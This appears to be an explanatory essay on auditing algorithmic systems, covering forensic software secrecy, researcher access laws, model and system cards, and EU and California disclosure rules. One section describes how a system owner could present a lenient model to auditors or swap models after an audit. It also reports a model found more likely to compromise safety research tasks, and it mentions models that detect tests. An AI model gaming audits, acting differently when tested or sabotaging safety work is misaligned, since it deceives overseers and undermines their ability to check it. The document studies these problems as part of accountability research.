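The defence also has to be able to run the program. Abebe and colleagues argue that reading its source code may expose programming mistakes but reveals little about how often the results are wrong. Developers often refuse to let the defence do either, claiming trade secrecy. The company behind one DNA program, TrueAllele, at first offered a defence team only the chance to read the code on an iPad and take notes with pen and paper. The team got better terms only after lawyers from across the country intervened.

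Contracts can keep out researchers too. Some developers forbid independent audits or refuse research licences, while assuring judges that scientists have reviewed their software. Abebe and colleagues discuss eight validation studies of TrueAllele. Its developer's chief executive co-authored seven of them and is thanked for his guidance in the eighth.

Abebe and colleagues want judges to protect real secrets by restricting who may see them, instead of denying the defence access. The Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2021, would have limited trade secrecy claims in criminal cases. Defendants also need experts, but the people who know a program best usually work for its developer. Abebe and colleagues suggest ready-made testing tools, standard affidavits about known weaknesses, and public money for technical staff in public defenders' offices.

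To find out how a website treats its customers, testers may have to pose as customers or collect pages automatically, and terms of service often forbid both. Researchers who wanted to use fictitious profiles to test job sites for discrimination feared prosecution under a US federal computer crime law. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal court held that merely breaking a site's terms was not a crime under that law. A company can still close the tester's accounts or sue for breach of contract.

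In 2021, Facebook closed the accounts of researchers at New York University. Volunteers had installed the researchers' browser extension, which recorded the political advertisements they saw. Facebook said it was protecting its users' privacy. The concern is legitimate, because collecting pages can expose people who never agreed to take part, but a company can also use it as a respectable reason to shut out a critic. A tester who fears losing access may avoid the most sensitive questions, much as a paid auditor may avoid offending a client.

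### Systems that change for the auditor

Testers who do get access may not see the system that customers see. The bank could recognise the auditor's applications and send them to a more lenient model. It could also answer honestly during the audit and replace the model afterwards.

*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) analyses a switch to a new model after an audit. It assumes that the auditor can repeat any earlier question, so the new model has to give the same answers to those questions but can change how it treats anyone they didn't cover.

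Suppose there are 10,000 possible applicants, half of them under 35. The auditor asks about 500 people in each half, and the model approves 300 in each group. If the model could only decide by a single income limit, these answers would show roughly where the limit was. The bank couldn't move the limit far without contradicting one of the answers, and the auditor could find it quickly by asking about incomes close to it.

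A model flexible enough to treat every applicant separately leaves the bank much more freedom. The bank could repeat every answer it had given the auditor, but refuse the other 4,500 younger applicants and accept the other 4,500 older ones. It would then approve 6% of the younger group and 96% of the older group. Choosing a different 500 from each group wouldn't have helped, because the auditor can't infer from one applicant's answer how the model treats anyone else.

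Godinot and colleagues prove more generally that if a model can fit any pattern of decisions, no strategy for choosing questions protects against such a switch better than picking them at random. In experiments with common types of model, they also found that more flexible models were harder to audit reliably. The large reduction in questions that Yadav and colleagues achieved with decision trees therefore depends on the bank keeping the model it showed the auditor.

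A real bank would have less freedom than this example suggests, since refusing nearly every young applicant would cost it money and provoke complaints. Random sampling is still a good way to measure the model as it was on the day of the audit. But it is hard to prove that the bank still uses that model, and better questions won't solve this problem. Godinot and colleagues argue that regulators need more than black-box access. A regulator could, for example, keep a copy of the audited model and compare it with the one in use.

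Testers without legal powers can look at decisions that the organisation has already made. ProPublica did this with COMPAS scores. The sheriff's office had assigned the scores to real defendants before any reporter asked for them, so nobody could adjust them for the test.

### Data access and legal protection

Few private companies have to answer public records requests, so outsiders may need another legal route to their data. The EU's Digital Services Act provides one for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The AI Now Institute notes that the act gives vetted researchers, as well as regulators, access to company data. Since detailed rules took effect on 29 October 2025, researchers have been able to apply to a national regulator for data that the companies don't publish.

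Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can protect the data. Their research must concern risks to society in the EU, such as threats to fundamental rights, or ways of reducing them. If the regulator approves, it sends the request to the company. The company then has 15 days to ask for changes if it believes that it doesn't have the data or that access would endanger security or confidential information. The regulator decides whether to grant them.

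A separate provision covers data already public on the platform, and researchers at non-profit organisations can also use this provision. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for several breaches of the Act. One breach was obstructing this kind of research, partly through terms of service that prohibited eligible researchers from collecting public data automatically.

The Act doesn't help everyone who tests against a company's interests. A commercial newspaper would struggle to qualify, and a defence lawyer preparing a case isn't doing the required kind of research. The Act also doesn't cover the bank's lending model. Raji and colleagues criticised it in 2022 for giving outside access only to academics, because journalists and campaign groups had found many of the most striking faults in algorithms.

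Access also doesn't protect a tester from a lawsuit. Raji and colleagues found that audit systems in other industries may give auditors legal immunity or protection against retaliation. In 2022, the US Justice Department directed federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. But this policy concerned security flaws, so it offered little protection to someone testing for discrimination, and it couldn't stop a company from suing.

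In 2024 a group led by Shayne Longpre, a researcher at MIT, proposed a "safe harbor" for people who test AI systems. Companies would promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for good-faith testing that follows agreed rules for disclosing flaws. A company that decided alone who was acting in good faith could still exclude its harshest critics, so the group suggested that independent bodies such as universities could approve researchers, or that companies could give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal.

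## Model cards as a record for readers outside the team

Most people who rely on a test had no part in running it. A regulator, an applicant or a smaller lender that wants to buy the bank's model can only go by what the testers wrote down. A model card is a short, standard document that tells these readers what a model is for, how its developer tested it and where it fails. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed cards of one or two pages and compared them with the datasheets that electronics makers provide for their components.

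A card describes the model's results in general, so it doesn't explain the decision about a particular applicant. The 32-year-old could learn from it how often the model refuses people under 35, but not why it refused this application. A card isn't a test either, since the bank could fill one in without testing anything. It presents claims about tests to people who didn't run them, and it is useful only if those people can understand the claims and have some reason to believe them.

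### The nine parts, with a card for the bank's model

Mitchell and colleagues suggest nine parts, which developers can adapt. The right-hand column is an invented card for the bank's model.

| Part | What it covers | What the bank might write |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Who built the model and when, its version and type, and whom to contact | "Version 2, built by our credit team in 2023. It uses 250 decision trees. Send questions to the credit review team." |
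| Intended use | The purposes and users the developer had in mind, and the uses it rules out | "For personal loans up to $20,000. Not for mortgages, business loans, setting interest rates or assessing job applicants." |
| Factors | Groups and conditions that may affect the results, and which of them the developer tested | "We tested age and sex. Results may also differ by ethnic group, but we do not hold that information." |
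| Metrics | The measures and threshold, and the reasons for choosing them | "Approval rates, and defaults within 12 months. The credit team set the limit at 0.5 to keep defaults below 4%." |
| Evaluation data | The cases in the test, and why the developer chose them | "A random sample of 1,000 applications that the model decided in 2024." |
| Training data | The same details if possible, or at least how the data divide among groups | "Loans made from 2016 to 2022. Only 3% of the borrowers were under 25." |
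| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and for combinations of groups, with margins of error | "See the table below." |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms and steps to reduce them | "The model uses age. A wrong refusal may push someone to a costlier lender." |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining gaps, and further tests that someone should run | "We do not know whether the people we refused would have repaid. We have not tested the model in a recession." |

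The results are the part that most needs care.

| Group | Applicants | Approved | Approval rate (95% interval) | Defaults among approved borrowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men under 35 | 200 | 110 | 55% (48–62%) | 5 (4.5%) |
| Men 35 and over | 300 | 190 | 63% (58–69%) | 7 (3.7%) |
| Women under 35 | 200 | 50 | 25% (19–31%) | 1 (2.0%) |
| Women 35 and over | 300 | 160 | 53% (48–59%) | 6 (3.8%) |
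| Everyone | 1,000 | 510 | 51% (48–54%) | 19 (3.7%) |

If the bank had split the results only by sex, the approval rates would have been 60% for men and 42% for women. A split by age alone would have given 58% for older applicants and 40% for younger ones. Neither split shows that the model approved only a quarter of young women. Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the problem with a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The company's secretaries were all white and its Black factory workers were all men, so a Black woman had no chance of a job. The judges concluded that the company could not have discriminated against Black women, because it hired women as secretaries and Black people for factory work.

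The last column is harder to interpret. Young women defaulted least often, but with one default in 50 loans, their true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 11%, so the low figure is only weak evidence that the bank is too strict with them. The card should give the number of cases too, because a reader who saw only "2.0%" would miss this uncertainty.

The idea of ruling out uses came partly from warning labels on food and toys. Like a label, a card can't prevent the uses it rules out. If the bank sold its model to another lender, the buyer could still use it for mortgages unless the contract prohibited that. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* that developers of freely downloadable models often choose standard open-source licences, which grant such broad rights that a separate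 list of banned uses may have no legal force.

In November 2026, OpenAI published a card for a classifier it had released to detect images of child sexual abuse. The card split results by estimated age, race and sex, and the split by race revealed a gap. According to Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, the main signal caught about 61% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. Mitchell and the other authors want OpenAI to investigate the gap and show improvement, but they also credit the company for disclosing it. Other developers of such classifiers publish no cards, so outsiders can't tell whether their classifiers are better or worse. A company that publishes a gap may therefore look worse than competitors that have never measured theirs, which gives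 companies a reason to stay silent.

### Who can read a card

Mitchell and colleagues hoped that model cards would serve many readers, including engineers and policymakers, and that people affected by a model might use them to seek a remedy. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) reports a concern that cards suit practitioners and regulators better than the people affected.

The most detailed evidence comes from two interview studies in *Interactive Model Cards* (Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues, 2022). Both used a real card for a language model that labels sentences as positive or negative (sentiment analysis). Crisan and colleagues first showed ten experts in machine learning, language processing and AI ethics a standard card, a mock-up of an interactive card, and a report on the model's performance for different kinds of sentence.

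Six of the ten experts said that the standard card's language and layout seemed better suited to engineers. All ten doubted that an analyst without training would understand the card or know what to do with it. Some said that terms such as "precision" and "recall" confuse even students of the subject. But one expert insisted that cards should stay standardised, because interaction makes them more subjective.

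Crisan and colleagues then built a working interactive card and interviewed 20 analysts who used machine learning models in their jobs but had no degree-level training in the field. Half wrote code at least weekly, and the rest rarely or never did. Each analyst explored the standard card while thinking aloud, then watched a demonstration of the interactive card and explored that.

After reading the standard card, almost half of the analysts couldn't correctly say what the model did. Four thought it sorted text in some general way, and one mistook the training dataset for the model. Three who gave the right answer weren't sure of it. This was partly because the developers had adapted the model from an earlier one, so the information was spread over two cards.

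The interactive card opened with a plain summary. Readers could type in their own sentences, upload data and define new groups, and the card displayed a warning when a group was too small for a reliable result. Eighteen of the 20 found it easier to read and understand than the standard card. The setup favoured the interactive card, because everyone saw it second, after a demonstration, and the researchers had built it themselves. The finding about the standard card is more reliable because it doesn't depend on this comparison.

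Some of the improvements did not depend on the card being interactive. The bank could begin its card with "This model estimates the risk that an applicant will not repay a personal loan" and define each measure in a sentence. Ruled-out uses and ethical warnings may be harder to explain. One analyst asked how to tell which uses were unintended, and only four thought the interactive card's features for examining sensitive cases might prompt a discussion. Two worried that more guidance on ethics and safety would make readers feel safer than they should.

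All 20 were analysts choosing tools for work, and someone a bank has just refused would probably find a standard card even harder. A card can still help that person if an adviser, journalist or regulator reads it on their behalf.

### What a card proves

If the bank writes in its card, "The model treats men and women fairly," a reader learns only what the bank is willing to claim. The table of results is better because it could turn out to be false, but the reader still has to take the bank's word for it.

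To let someone else repeat the test, the bank would have to identify the model version, the applications in the sample, the threshold, and how it handled missing balances. An outsider with access could then run the same calculation and check whether 50 of the 200 young women were approved. The bank could still publish a false figure, but it would run a greater risk of being caught.

The strongest evidence is a result that an outsider has checked. The card should name the outsider and give their figures as well as the bank's. The check covers only the results that the outsider repeated.

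Mitchell and colleagues wrote that a card's usefulness and accuracy depend on the integrity of its creators, and doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards enough to prevent misleading ones. They also recommended outside audits, and wanted developers to use public test data where possible. A bank can't publish its customers' loan records, so few outsiders could repeat its tests without a regulator's help. OpenAI's classifier is an extreme case, because possessing the test images is a crime in most countries. OpenAI tested it with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American non-profit, using restricted data from past cases.

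The missing details are often ones that nobody needs to keep secret. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) collected 213 results for OpenAI's GPT-5, published by 19 organisations and covering 118 benchmarks. For 202 of them, the record lacked at least one of two basic settings: the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, and the maximum answer length. The reports on DNA-matching software had similar gaps. Many of the GPT-5 results came from outsiders, so the problem isn't limited to developers reporting on their own models.

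*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that outsiders couldn't reproduce several of the strongest results in Anthropic's report on the two models. Some depended on internal testing tools, very large computing budgets or versions of the model that customers can't use. The researchers found similar limits in reports by OpenAI and Google, and judged Anthropic more open than either about comparisons with competitors.

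The same report also disclosed that the UK's AI Security Institute had found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Simula's researchers complain that Anthropic quietly placed this finding beneath a reassuring headline. A hurried reader might remember only the headline, so including an outside check doesn't guarantee that a card gives a fair impression.

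### From two pages to two hundred

A card for the bank's model would leave out much of what determines a refusal. The bank also has software that fetches the account balance, a rule for missing figures, loan officers who may overrule the score, and a team that handles complaints. A system card is meant to cover all of this. *AI System Disclosures*, from the US government agency NTIA, describes it as a way to disclose how an entire system, often made up of several models, performs a particular task.

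*System Cards for AI-Based Automated Decision Systems* (Gursoy and Kakadiaris, 2022) uses the term "system card" for a proposed scorecard that would present the outcome of a formal audit. Its 56 criteria cover how people develop, assess, correct and assure the data, model, code and surrounding system. Companies that build frontier models, by contrast, write their own system cards.

Those companies' system cards also tend to cover less than the whole system. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) found that most concentrate on the underlying model and omit other components and their safeguards, such as access controls, record-keeping and limits on use. A customer may therefore learn how a model scored on a dangerous-knowledge test but not who has access to the system that runs it.

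Model cards have grown very long. Anthropic's card for Claude 3.5 had six pages of assessment in June 2024, while its card for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 had more than 200 pages, according to Workroom Productions' *How do LLM Makers Assess their Models?* (2026). Campsie, Hall and a co-author gathered 22 model and system cards for *Model cards...collect 'em all?* (2026). The system cards averaged about 30,700 words, which would take most people over two hours to read.

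The additional material is often valuable. A two-page card would have no room to describe how a model behaves when it detects signs of a test. But Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, warn that too much information, or information in the wrong form, can make an organisation opaque, intentionally or not. They argue that records should fit the forum that will judge them. A company could do this by publishing a two-page card with links to the full evidence, so that engineers and policymakers can each read as much as they need.

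Model cards are hard to compare. Campsie and colleagues found that companies test different things, and that two companies reporting the same benchmark may have used different tools or settings. Some cards also depend on earlier ones. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, for GPT-5.2, describes the safety approach as largely the same as in the cards for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, so a reader has to consult all three, and the analysts Crisan and colleagues interviewed struggled with only two.

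### What the documents leave out

Chae and colleagues found that 498 of the 500 most downloaded models on the platform Hugging Face in January 2026 had some kind of card, and 376 had safety-specific fields. Many of the safety statements were of little use. A developer might warn that a model "may generate harmful content" without describing any test, any failure it had seen or the conditions that made failures more likely. Developers also rarely disclosed whether they had trained their model on another model's output, so users couldn't tell where its behaviour came from.

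*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found a similar imbalance in 100 Hugging Face cards. More than 90% covered the model's design, its computing needs and the measures used to evaluate it, but over 80% contained nothing on interpretability.

Developers may have little commercial reason to write better cards. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), which analysed about 32,000 cards, found that having a card had a moderate effect on downloads. But Chae and colleagues found almost no relation between a model's popularity and how thoroughly its developer documented safety and permitted uses, which depended more on the developer's own habits. Users seem to care whether a card exists but pay little attention to its contents, though neither result proves this.

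Large companies don't necessarily disclose more than small ones. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose about their main models, and the average was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, which suggests that the criteria can be met. Stanford HAI announced the results in *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). The index measures disclosure, so a company could score well by describing a poor model honestly.

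Documentation is even sparser for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes an index that identified 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy, only four of which had any published safety evaluation of the agent itself. A card for the model inside an agent isn't enough, because the agent can also use tools and act on other people's systems.

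Some model cards are published late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but didn't publish its model card until weeks later, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. Campsie and colleagues note that xAI's Grok models had no extensive card until Grok 4.6. A customer who starts using a model before its card is published has to decide without that evidence, and the developer has less reason to publish an awkward result promptly.

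### Documents that the law requires

Lawmakers have begun to require some of this documentation, but much of it never reaches the public.

| Document | Public | Business customers | Regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: technical documentation for a high-risk system | No | No | Yes, on request |
| EU: instructions for using a high-risk system | No | Yes | Yes, as part of the technical documentation |
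| EU: technical documentation for a general-purpose model | No | No | Yes, on request |
| EU: information for companies that build on a general-purpose model | No | Yes | Yes, on request |
| EU: summary of a general-purpose model's training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| California: transparency report on a frontier model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| California: summary of catastrophic risks from internal use | No | No | Yes |

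#### The European Union

Under the AI Act, the developer of a high-risk system, such as one for credit scoring, must prepare technical documentation before putting it on the market. The documentation covers the system's purpose, design, training data and test results. The developer must also give deployers instructions that include the system's accuracy, its known risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. These instructions are the closest thing in the Act to a model card. If the bank built its own model, it would be both developer and deployer, so no outside customer would receive the instructions. The 32-year-old has no right to either document.

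These duties apply to credit scoring from December 2027, but developers still lack most of the technical standards for meeting them. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, notes that only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by then.

Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have had documentation duties since August 2025. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice includes a Model Documentation Form, on which a company records details such as the model's design, training process, data, computing and energy use. Each item is marked for the EU's AI Office, national authorities or companies that build on the model. Those companies should receive their items without asking, while the authorities have to request theirs. The Code encourages companies to consider publishing the information but doesn't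 require it. Open-source models are mostly exempt from these duties unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

The European Parliament points out that, unlike following an official standard, following the Code doesn't create a legal presumption that a company has complied. By October 2026, the European Commission hadn't requested such a standard for general-purpose models.

Every developer of a general-purpose model, including open-source developers, must publish a summary of its training data. The Commission has been able to enforce this since 2 August 2026. Five days later, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported a preliminary count of 39 published summaries and about 20 more that seemed to be due, although the second number partly depends on which versions count as separate models. The researchers gave most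 of the summaries a C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. Some were so hard to find that the researchers came across them by accident. No company listed the specific websites it had collected data from, even though the official template asks for them.

#### California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so it wouldn't apply to the bank's 250 trees. These developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially changed model. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the report's basic contents include the release date, intended uses and restrictions, and a way to contact the developer.

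Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose whether outsiders took part. A system card can serve as the report. According to Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*, a company must publish the report no later than the model, but may remove trade secrets. This deadline should discourage late cards. Large developers must separately inform California's Office of Emergency Services about risks from using their models internally, normally every three months.

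Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) criticises the law for requiring companies to disclose their intentions but not to prove they have carried them out. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) defends the approach as a way to gather evidence while the technology changes quickly, but accepts that California needs stronger ways to check what companies report. The law already bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025) and requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish.

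In September 2026, the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking that last rule. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI had published a framework in May under which it would assign each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. The system cards for its next three releases, among them GPT-6 Astra, contained no such tiers. OpenAI had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project says doesn't include an assessment of loss of control. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied.

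The accusation remains unproven, but the Midas Project could make it by comparing the system cards with the framework, without testing a model or seeing a confidential document. A breach can cost up to $1 million, a small sum for OpenAI. Each company also writes its own framework, so it can reduce the risk of a breach by promising less.
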